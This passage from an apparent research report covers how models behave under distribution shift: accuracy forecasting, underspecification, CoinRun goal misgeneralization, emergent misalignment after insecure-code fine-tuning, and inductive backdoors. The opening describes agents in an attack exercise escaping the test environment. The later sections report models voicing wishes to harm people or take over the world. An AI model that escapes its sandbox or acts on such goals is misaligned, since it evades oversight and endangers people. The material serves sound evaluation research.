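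For the designers, this was novelty in DARPA's sense, because it violated the assumption that the test was closed. Unlike the other unfamiliar situations in this section, it wasn't deliberately built into the test. The incidents prove that such failures can happen, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody sampled the conditions or counted the times an agent could have got out and didn't. We also can't assume the agents would have done the same in ordinary use, because an agent told to attack something is in an unusual situation and may treat whatever it can reach as part of the exercise.

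A test plan for agents should therefore cover the test environment. Before the first run, engineers can check what an agent could reach from inside, and they can put a harmless decoy just outside the permitted area to see whether agents stay within it. During the run, someone with the authority to stop it also needs to watch the network traffic, because the final score might not show that an agent had left the test environment.

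## Predicting accuracy in new conditions from ordinary test scores

All of these tests need right answers for the new situations, and those can be expensive to get. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays on file, but a radiologist has to read each one before anyone can score a pneumonia detector on it. It would be much cheaper to forecast the detector's accuracy at that hospital from its score at Mount Sinai and the hospital's X-rays without diagnoses. Such forecasts are often accurate, but guaranteeing their accuracy requires assumptions that the researcher can't confirm from those X-rays.

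### A bound that is true but loose

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound for problems with two possible answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. It holds for every rule in the family that the learning algorithm can choose from:

error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + ½d + λ

The distance d measures how much the old and new inputs differ with respect to this family of rules. Half of it, ½d, is the largest gap, across all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree on the old inputs and how often they disagree on the new ones. If two possible detectors disagree on 5% of the images at the old hospital and 30% at the new one, ½d is at least 0.25. Measuring this gap doesn't require any diagnoses.

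λ is the lowest sum of error rates that a single rule can achieve across the two hospitals. If the best rule is wrong on 4% of the old images and 6% of the new ones, λ is 0.10. When the two hospitals define pneumonia differently, λ is large because no rule can match both definitions. Measuring λ requires labels from the new hospital, so a researcher without them has to assume that it is small.

The proof compares the detector with this best joint rule. At the old hospital, the two disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Moving to the new hospital changes the disagreement rate by at most ½d. The detector's error rate there is at most the new disagreement rate plus the joint rule's error rate, which gives the bound.

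To estimate d, a researcher can train a second classifier, of a suitable kind, to guess which hospital an image came from. If it sees equal numbers of images from each hospital and the lowest error rate it could achieve is e, then ½d = 1 − 2e. Suppose the pneumonia detector is wrong on 10% of the old images, λ is 0.10, and the second classifier is right 95% of the time. Then ½d is 0.90, and the upper bound on the detector's error at the new hospital is 110%, which is uninformative because no detector's error can exceed 100%. If the second classifier were right only 60% of the time, the bound would be 40%, even if the detector's actual error was 12%. Zech and colleagues' classifier distinguished Mount Sinai images from NIH images more than 99.9% of the time.

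The bound is loose because it applies to every rule in the family, including one that relies on the metal tokens in the corner of the X-ray. A detector that ignores the tokens might lose no accuracy in the new conditions, but the same bound applies to it.

Estimating d from a sample adds another term, 4√((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled images from each hospital, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. For a simple weighted sum of nine measurements, V is 10. With 100,000 images from each hospital and 95% confidence, the term adds 20 percentage points for that weighted sum, and it would add far more than 100 for a large neural network.

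The distance can still help rank new conditions by how much trouble to expect. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detectors trained to recognise one language model's writing on text from another. The detectors tended to catch a larger share of the second model's text when a simple classifier confused the two models' texts more often, with a correlation of 0.755. That correlation accounts for about 57% of the variation, which is useful for choosing what to test first but too little to support a reliability claim. The correlation also doesn't cover false alarms on human writing.

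Training a model to represent old and new inputs similarly reduces the distance between them, but doesn't necessarily reduce the error. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested several methods that do this on data with spurious correlations, meaning features that go with the right answer in training but may not elsewhere. Most of the existing methods it compared did poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. One likely reason is that they can match the backgrounds of the pictures rather than the objects.

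### What no method can guarantee

A better algorithm can't remove the need for assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that have labelled data from the old conditions and only unlabelled data from the new ones. They considered three assumptions:

- The old and new inputs are close, as measured by d.
- Some rule in the family has a low error in both places, so λ is small.
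- The right answer for any given input stays the same (covariate shift).

The first two together are enough for learning to succeed, but no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed with covariate shift and only one of them. However much data it gets, any algorithm will in some cases have at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new inputs.

The simplest example uses evenly spaced marks on a ruler. All the training cases lie on odd marks and are healthy, and all the new cases lie on even marks and are sick. Each allowed rule picks a cut-off point and calls everything to its left sick. The two sets are almost indistinguishable under these rules, because any stretch of the ruler holds about as many odd marks as even ones. The right answer at each mark also never changes, since no mark appears in both sets. But the rule that fits the training data calls everything healthy, so it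 is wrong on nearly every new case.

The unlabelled cases can't reveal the problem, because they would look exactly the same if the even marks were healthy too. Any rule's error rates in these two possible worlds add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Forecasting accuracy without labels also fails. A detector that is wrong on 10% of the new cases in one world is wrong on 90% in the other, and a forecaster can't tell which error rate to predict because the unlabelled data are the same in both.

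Assuming covariate shift and a small λ is not enough, because a good rule exists but the training data don't identify it. Similarly, what Plaut's coffee robot should do about a vase couldn't be learned from scenes without vases.

The theorems mean that a proposal to guarantee accuracy at a new site from unlabelled data alone relies on some further assumption, and that "the disease looks the same everywhere" isn't enough. They don't show that forecasts usually fail, since real diseases don't alternate between odd and even marks.

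### Test sets collected twice

The evidence from real data is more encouraging. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedures for collecting the test pictures in CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in a thousand. They took new pictures from the same sources and gave labellers the same instructions, producing 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

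Every model they tested did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

For example, the model ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet pictures. The line predicts 66.7% on the new pictures, and the model scored 67.0%.

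The researchers concluded that scores dropped because the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. Overfitting to the test didn't fit the results. The newest models came after almost a decade of tuning on the same pictures, so overfitting should have made them lose the most, but they lost the least. Chance couldn't explain the drops either, as it would move a score by only about one point. So a difference in picture selection too subtle for the researchers to prevent was enough to lower the best ImageNet model's score by almost 11 points.

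### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked whether the pattern held for larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in new conditions against its accuracy on ordinary test data.

They plotted the scores on a probit scale, because a straight line between raw percentages can't hold everywhere. For example, the CIFAR-10 formula above gives a model with 40% accuracy an impossible new score of −5%. The probit scale replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. On this scale, the points for most shifts fell close to a straight line. R² in the table is the share of the variation in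 new scores that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data and new conditions | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, re-collected pictures | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, re-collected pictures (first new set) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, new camera sites, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
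| Wildlife photos, new camera sites, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. The line was usually well below where accuracy would be equal on the ordinary test and in the new conditions, so the models lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On the tumour images from WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% at the new hospital. When the researchers added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures themselves.

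They had predicted that second result from a simple mathematical model. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction, multiplies the distance between their centres by α and multiplies their spread by γ. The probit of a linear classifier's new accuracy is then very nearly α/γ times the probit of its old accuracy. For example, if α is 0.7 and the spread stays the same, an accuracy of 97.7% (a probit of 2) falls to 91.9% (a probit of 1.4). The random movement hardly matters because, with so many dimensions, it is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction a given classifier relies on. But an adversary who knows the classifier can choose a direction that isn't perpendicular, and then the linear relationship between the old and new probits no longer holds.

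Even when a line perfectly relates ordinary test scores to accuracy in new conditions, researchers need labeled data from those conditions to find it. They have to score several models on that data before they can use the line to predict the next model's accuracy.

### Pretrained, language and vision-language models

Models pretrained on a large outside dataset don't always follow the same line as models trained only on the task's own data. Miller and colleagues found that image models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife photos. Models tested on CIFAR-10 without any training on its images also left the line. A forecaster therefore has to fit the line to models trained in a similar way to the one being predicted.

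Fine-tuned language models have looked more uniform. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that models built on different base models all fell on one line in question answering. The researchers suspect that the base models had learned from similar text. The result is encouraging for forecasting, but it comes from a task with short answers that are easy to mark, so it gives little evidence about an agent working through a hundred steps.

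In vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, accuracy in new conditions can rise while ordinary test scores fall. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on questions where a spurious correlation misleads models. As the share of such questions increased, accuracy rose on kinds of spurious correlation that the models had not seen in fine-tuning, but it fell on ordinary questions.

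Good results on one new test set may also fail to predict good results on another. Scores on two sets can be strongly correlated just because models with better ordinary performance do better on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of each score that ordinary performance predicts, then correlates what remains. This tests whether a model that scores higher than predicted on one new set also does so on another. Researchers who claim that a training method improves robustness in general should report how scores compare with these predictions on several new sets.

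For the leading language models, whose training data are secret, outsiders can't even say which test belongs on which axis.

### Forecasting from agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) describes a way to estimate the line without labels. Two models agree on an input if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so counting agreements requires only the models and the inputs.

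The researcher trains several models and measures how often each pair agrees on old inputs and on new ones. If accuracy lies on a line on the probit scale, the agreement rates usually lie on a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The agreement line can therefore stand in for the accuracy line. Suppose it is

new probit = 0.9 × old probit − 0.3

and a model has 95% accuracy on ordinary test data. Its old probit is 1.645, so the forecast is 1.18, or about 88% accuracy. The method also has a built-in check. If the agreement rates don't form a line, accuracy probably doesn't either, and the researcher shouldn't make a forecast.

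In the 2024 work on foundation models, the better version of these forecasts had an average error of about 2% on re-collected CIFAR-10 pictures and 5% on artificially damaged ones, beating the competing methods on both. On damaged ImageNet pictures, its average error was 14.2%, slightly more than the 13.4% of one competing method, DOC-Feat. The figures for damaged pictures leave out shifts where agreement rates correlated poorly. That is a fair way to use the method, but a buyer gets no forecast for a new hospital where agreement rates correlate poorly.

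Agreement between models is a poor guide to their accuracy when they make the same mistakes. If two detectors are each right on 70% of images and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of images. If both rely on the same shortcut and fail on the same images, they agree on 100%. In the experiments in *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when there were no spurious correlations but was higher than accuracy when there were, so a forecast based on agreement would be too optimistic. The forecast is therefore least trustworthy when a shared shortcut stops working, which is often the failure a buyer most wants to know about.

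The method is also hard to extend to agents. Two agents can both complete a refund correctly by different steps, or leave a computer in slightly different states, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as agreement.

### When better scores mean worse performance

The line can also slope downwards, meaning that models with higher ordinary scores do worse in new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this effect with satellite images. They linked the label to the region of the world, which gave models a shortcut, and corrupted labels with a probability of 50%. They trained more than 400 models. Among those that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy in the new conditions.

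Both conditions were necessary. The line sloped upwards as usual when the shortcut was present but the labels were clean. It also did so, though less clearly, when the models had not memorised all the wrong labels, for example because the researchers had stopped training early. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a model can fit a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the task, and that each such feature is one more thing a shift can disturb. In a simple simulation with noisy labels, more training data made the problem worse because it added more wrong labels to memorise.

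A 50% corruption rate is extreme, so the experiment shows only that reversal is possible. Projects that label their data with automatic software, as Zech and colleagues did, should still check how many labels are wrong before relying on the line.

A broader objection is that the line may look dependable because misleading cues still work in the new test sets. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Suppose the background gives the right answer for 95% of the training pictures and 90% of the new ones, while a model that looks at the animal's shape is right 85% of the time in both. The background model does better on both sets, so ordinary scores seem to predict which model will do better on new pictures. If the new pictures mostly showed cows on sand, and the background was right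 only 10% of the time, the background model would do far worse than the shape model.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the shifts in most widely used test sets may be large but don't make relying on a shortcut hurt accuracy. They identified conditions under which a test can reveal reliance on shortcuts, and showed that a strong upward line shouldn't appear when those conditions hold. Such a line therefore suggests that the test can't measure what its makers intended.

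The line still holds for the shifts in those test sets. Real users would face later satellite images, for example, and ordinary scores did predict accuracy on them. The disagreement is about whether harmful changes in shortcuts are rare in practice or only rare in benchmarks.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found evidence that cases where models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse are not so rare, even inside the benchmarks. Their method searches a test set for groups of such cases, and some of the groups it found contained more than half of the test set. An average can hide even a group that large. If one model scores 60% on both halves of a test set, and a second scores 80% on one half and 50% on the other, the second model's overall score is still five points higher.

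The groups found among chest X-rays made medical sense. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that models with better overall diagnoses did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. A search for groups that break a pattern can find some by chance, so anyone using the method should confirm each group on models not used in the search.

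Labelling a small sample is an easy way to check any of these forecasts. If a radiologist reads 100 randomly chosen images from the new hospital and the detector is right on 70, its accuracy there is probably between 61% and 79%, whatever kind of shift has occurred. A forecast of 88% based on agreement would then be too high, and the hospital should discard it. But only about five of the 100 images would come from a group that makes up 5% of patients, so the radiologist should also read extra images from any group in which the detector might be relying on a shortcut.

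## Finding out which rule a system has learned

If two pneumonia detectors have the same ordinary score, the accuracy lines that Miller and colleagues fitted give the same forecast for both, so they don't help a hospital choose between them. But one detector may rely on the lungs and the other partly on the metal tokens in the corner of the X-ray, in which case the two will act differently at a hospital with different tokens. To predict that difference, a researcher needs to know which rule each detector has learned.

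### Fifty copies of one model

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines underspecification, in which models with equal scores have learned different rules. Its simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, an infected person stays infectious for D days on average and, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infects β others per day. Early infections therefore grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine that difference but not β or D separately.

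For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both settings fit the early cases equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the long infectious period, compared with less than 5% with the short one. More early case counts wouldn't show which forecast is right, though a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

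The researchers looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the same ImageNet pictures. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the network's starting values. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from the same pretrained network. They tested all the copies on damaged pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

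| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the pixelated scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about 11 percentage points apart. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on damaged ones. This is compatible with the accuracy lines, because BiT's advantage over ResNet-50 is much larger than the differences between copies. Ordinary scores are useful for comparing very different models, but not for choosing between models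 that are nearly equal.

Copies with the same accuracy can give different answers. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures on average, and on 51% of ObjectNet pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical and language models. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but the researchers calculated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions did about equally well on the ordinary test, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between how strongly a version associated each job with women and the real share of women in that job ranged from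 0.3 to 0.7.

Some failures have a different cause. In one case that D'Amour and colleagues describe, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a classifier learned to use the ink. The ink helped on those pictures, so any copy with the best possible score would have used it. Training several copies can help separate such failures from underspecification. If copies with equal ordinary scores behave differently in new conditions, the training data didn't determine their behaviour. But if they all fail in the same way, the data may still have been ambiguous, because the training algorithm might favour the same rule every time.

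### The agent that ran past the coin

This happened in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of each level and has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents practised on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Plaut reports that by the end of such training, an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time.

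The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places and ran the agent without further training. It still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same. The reward was correct, since agents received it only for getting the coin. But on every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward.

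"Go to the right-hand end" could mean either moving right or finding the wall. To separate them, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. The coin still had some effect, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same failure with the original training. But an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. Plaut and his coauthors have since used CoinRun to study agents that ask for help.

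### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also have missed the coin, but for a different reason. Langosco and colleagues call that a failure of capability generalization, meaning that the skill didn't carry over to the new conditions. In goal misgeneralization, the skill carries over, but the agent uses it to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

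Competent pursuit of the wrong goal can do more harm than incompetence and is harder to notice. Suppose a refund agent has trained only on requests from genuine customers. "Pay customers who are owed money" and "pay anyone who asks" would fit the training data equally well. If the agent can't handle a change in the payment software, it will probably produce error messages, and someone will look into them. But if it has learned to pay anyone who asks, it will pay fraudsters quickly and without error messages.

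Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for goal misgeneralization. It compares the explanation that an agent was heading for some goal with the explanation that it followed fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low but the agent's path is more probable under the goal explanation. In an experiment on a small grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a goal explained paths that led reliably to the goal's old position, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random after the starting point had moved.

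The test requires a list of possible goals and a probability for each, and the researchers say that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in complex environments. Nobody could write that list for an agent with a computer and a web browser. Researchers can still run the simpler kind of experiment, where they create a situation in which two candidate rules lead to different actions and see which rule the agent follows.

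### Insecure code and unrelated threats

In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer requests for code with programs that contained security flaws, without mentioning the flaws to the user. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. In "Overtrained, Not Misaligned", Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give the rates as 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

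*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two comparisons from the original experiment. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So training on insecure code wasn't enough to cause the effect, which apparently depended on the code being written without a legitimate reason.

Betley and other colleagues followed this up in "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" (2025). They fine-tuned a model to use 19th-century names for birds. On questions unrelated to birds, the model then sometimes answered as if it were living in that century, for instance citing the telegraph as a recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and didn't identify him, but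 together they led the model to adopt his persona. As in CoinRun, the training data fit more than one rule. "Use old names for birds" and "answer like someone from the 19th century" give the same answers when every question is about birds.

### How far the effect reproduces

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They gave each model 240 sentences to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the average scores of the secure-code and insecure-code versions to control for any general damage that fine-tuning does.

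GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both random seeds. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the two versions was 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other. Three more models showed a clear effect with only one of the seeds. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, had a gap of 2.1 points with one seed and 1.0 with the other, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance. So a single training run can't establish whether a model is susceptible.

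Larger models were more susceptible in this study (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models), but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size among eight open models and 13 training datasets. It covered more kinds of harmful data but trained each of its 104 pairs of model and dataset with only one random seed. The type of data may matter more than size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice.

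Small details of the data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this effect to the length of the responses in the training data. After evening out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the training examples but kept their content. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into computer functions that returned the same advice. Such changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Anyone who reports a rate for emergent misalignment should therefore also give the model, data, format, number of seeds and test questions.

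### Goal, role or confusion

Behavior called "misalignment" may come from error or confusion, although the word suggests that the model has acquired a harmful goal. Schmidt Sciences asks researchers to find signs that would distinguish an unintended goal from these other causes.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning confused the models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, all eight models gave less coherent answers after fine-tuning, and some also lost ability. In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment, one of the largest changes was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Either confusion or dishonesty would make a model do worse on this test. But confusion alone doesn't explain why models fine-tuned on insecure code made threats more often than those fine-tuned on secure code, or why deception was among the behaviours that increased most consistently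 across the eight models.

Another possibility is role-play. A language model learns from the writing of all kinds of people, including villains, and fine-tuning may make it more likely to write in a villain's voice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for a version of this, in which fine-tuning draws on a persona the model could already represent.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much the presentation of harmful text can matter, even without fine-tuning. The researchers put eight pieces of bad financial or sports advice into the prompt. When they presented the advice as examples of how the assistant answers, 32–34% of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with about 1% when they presented it as documents. The model seems to have continued playing the role shown in the examples. This makes role-play a more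 plausible explanation for fine-tuned models too, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning works the same way.

Li and colleagues dispute that harmful fine-tuning switches a model completely to an evil persona. When they told a model in its prompt to be evil, a question's similarity to the fine-tuning data didn't affect how evil the answer was. But after harmful fine-tuning, models behaved worse on questions more like those they had trained on. The fine-tuning result looks more like a habit spreading to similar situations than a complete change of character.

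AI models did the scoring in both this study and Schreiber and Goldstein's. Their scores correlated at only about 0.6 with human readers' scores in this study and with another AI model's scores in Schreiber and Goldstein's, so small differences in these results mean little.

None of this shows a stable harmful goal. These experiments mostly score single answers, whereas the CoinRun agent had to overcome obstacles over a whole level. A closer equivalent would give a fine-tuned model a long task with an opportunity to cause harm, block the easiest way of causing it, and test whether the model looks for another. A model playing a villain might also do this, so the experiment would measure how persistent the behaviour is, not whether the model has a harmful goal of its own. Persistence is probably more useful to know for a company deciding whether to use the model.

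### Which rules training favours

When several rules fit the data, the training process determines which one the model learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn rules that are simpler or that give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. In one of their games, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned points only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

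Researchers can also measure such preferences directly. The same team trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. This result may not hold for a different network or different objects, but the method needs few resources and works for many pairs of rules. Testing many pairs might reveal preferences general enough to predict the next case.

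The favoured rule can also change as training continues. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before any broader misalignment appeared. The section on training discusses whether stopping early is a reliable remedy.

### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests cover only the situations someone thought to build. A researcher who could identify the rule from the model's internals might predict its behaviour in other situations too. But, as CoinRun shows, the evidence has to be about the part of the model that determines the action.

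Langosco and colleagues used a training method that produces two connected parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how many points will follow. They found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no noticeable difference. With the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall. Someone who had looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there, but the actor had learned a different rule, and the agent always went through the wall.

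Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing something inside a model and observing the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three misaligned versions of one small language model. In each version, it identified five attention heads, components that move information between words. Some of these heads were in the same places in all three versions. Replacing the heads' contributions with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers more than replacing the contributions of comparable heads. This shows that the identified heads help cause the behaviour in that model, but not that they would do so in another.

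Li and colleagues found that internal patterns don't always carry over, even between versions of the same model. Earlier work had suggested that different harmful datasets shift a model's internal numbers in the same direction. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

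They were more successful at predicting which questions would cause trouble. Before any harmful training, they recorded the original model's internal numbers for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts, then measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to that average tended to get more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

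This is promising because the measurement needs only the original model and the planned training data. But the researchers calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. They also reported the best-performing layer of each network, though many other layers gave similar results. In three of the four datasets, open-ended questions tended to be closer to the training data, which may explain part of the effect. Distance also did not predict how answers would change when the researchers reworded a prompt. To predict that, they had to fit a more detailed measure to the answers of models they had already fine-tuned.

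Victoria Li, Jenny Kaufmann and colleagues studied a more controlled case in "Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?" (2025). They trained hundreds of small models on an artificial task that several rules could solve. Patterns in the models' attention on familiar data helped predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar data. But disabling those patterns didn't stop some models from following the rule, so a pattern can help predict a model's behavior without causing it.

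### A competition to predict fragile answers

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, planned for the second half of 2026, tests this kind of prediction on much stronger models. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest for AI systems that solve competition problems. Entrants in the challenge get a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a named type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*).

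The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, adding irrelevant information, moving the same mathematics to another subject, and adding typing errors. Some edits by mathematicians exploit unstated conventions, and others make the problem impossible to solve. The organisers write each solution as a short program, so they can change the numbers and calculate the new answer automatically. They label a model's answer as fragile if the model gets most of the changed versions wrong, and leave out unclear cases. In their trials, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording. They chose such examples to show that the changes can work, so the results don't indicate how often models fail.

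An entry's score is the share of cases it classifies correctly, and random guessing scores 50%. The organisers tried two simple methods on a small model that had ranked among the top three in the latest AIMO contest. A classifier that used the model's internal numbers at the end of the problem scored 58%, and one that used signs of the model's confidence while it worked through the solution scored 69%. The results varied by 7.5 and 10 points respectively, so the difference between the methods is uncertain.

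The design's strengths are that the shifts have names, the test problems are secret, and the entries run on the organisers' computers without an internet connection. But entrants may use any information about a model, including its outputs, so a high score would show that looking inside the model helped only if the entry beat the best method that used outputs alone. Every type of model in the secret test also appears in the public data, so the competition tests predictions about new problems more than about new models.

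The test is also small. The organisers plan about 240 cases. If the cases were independent, a score of 69% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. But they come from only 30 problems and about eight models, and if the models tended to fail on the same problems, the margin could be as large as 17 points. Štefánik and colleagues planned to publish the final results on 1 December 2026.

### What would count as understanding

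Writing down a prediction before the test is a better standard than explaining a failure afterwards, when a convincing explanation is easy to find. The prediction should specify the shift, what the system will do and how often, and what result would prove it wrong. In the refund example, a researcher might write, "When the request comes from someone other than the account holder, the first agent will pay in at least 30% of cases and the second in fewer than 5%." If both agents refuse every time, the researcher has misunderstood at least one of them.

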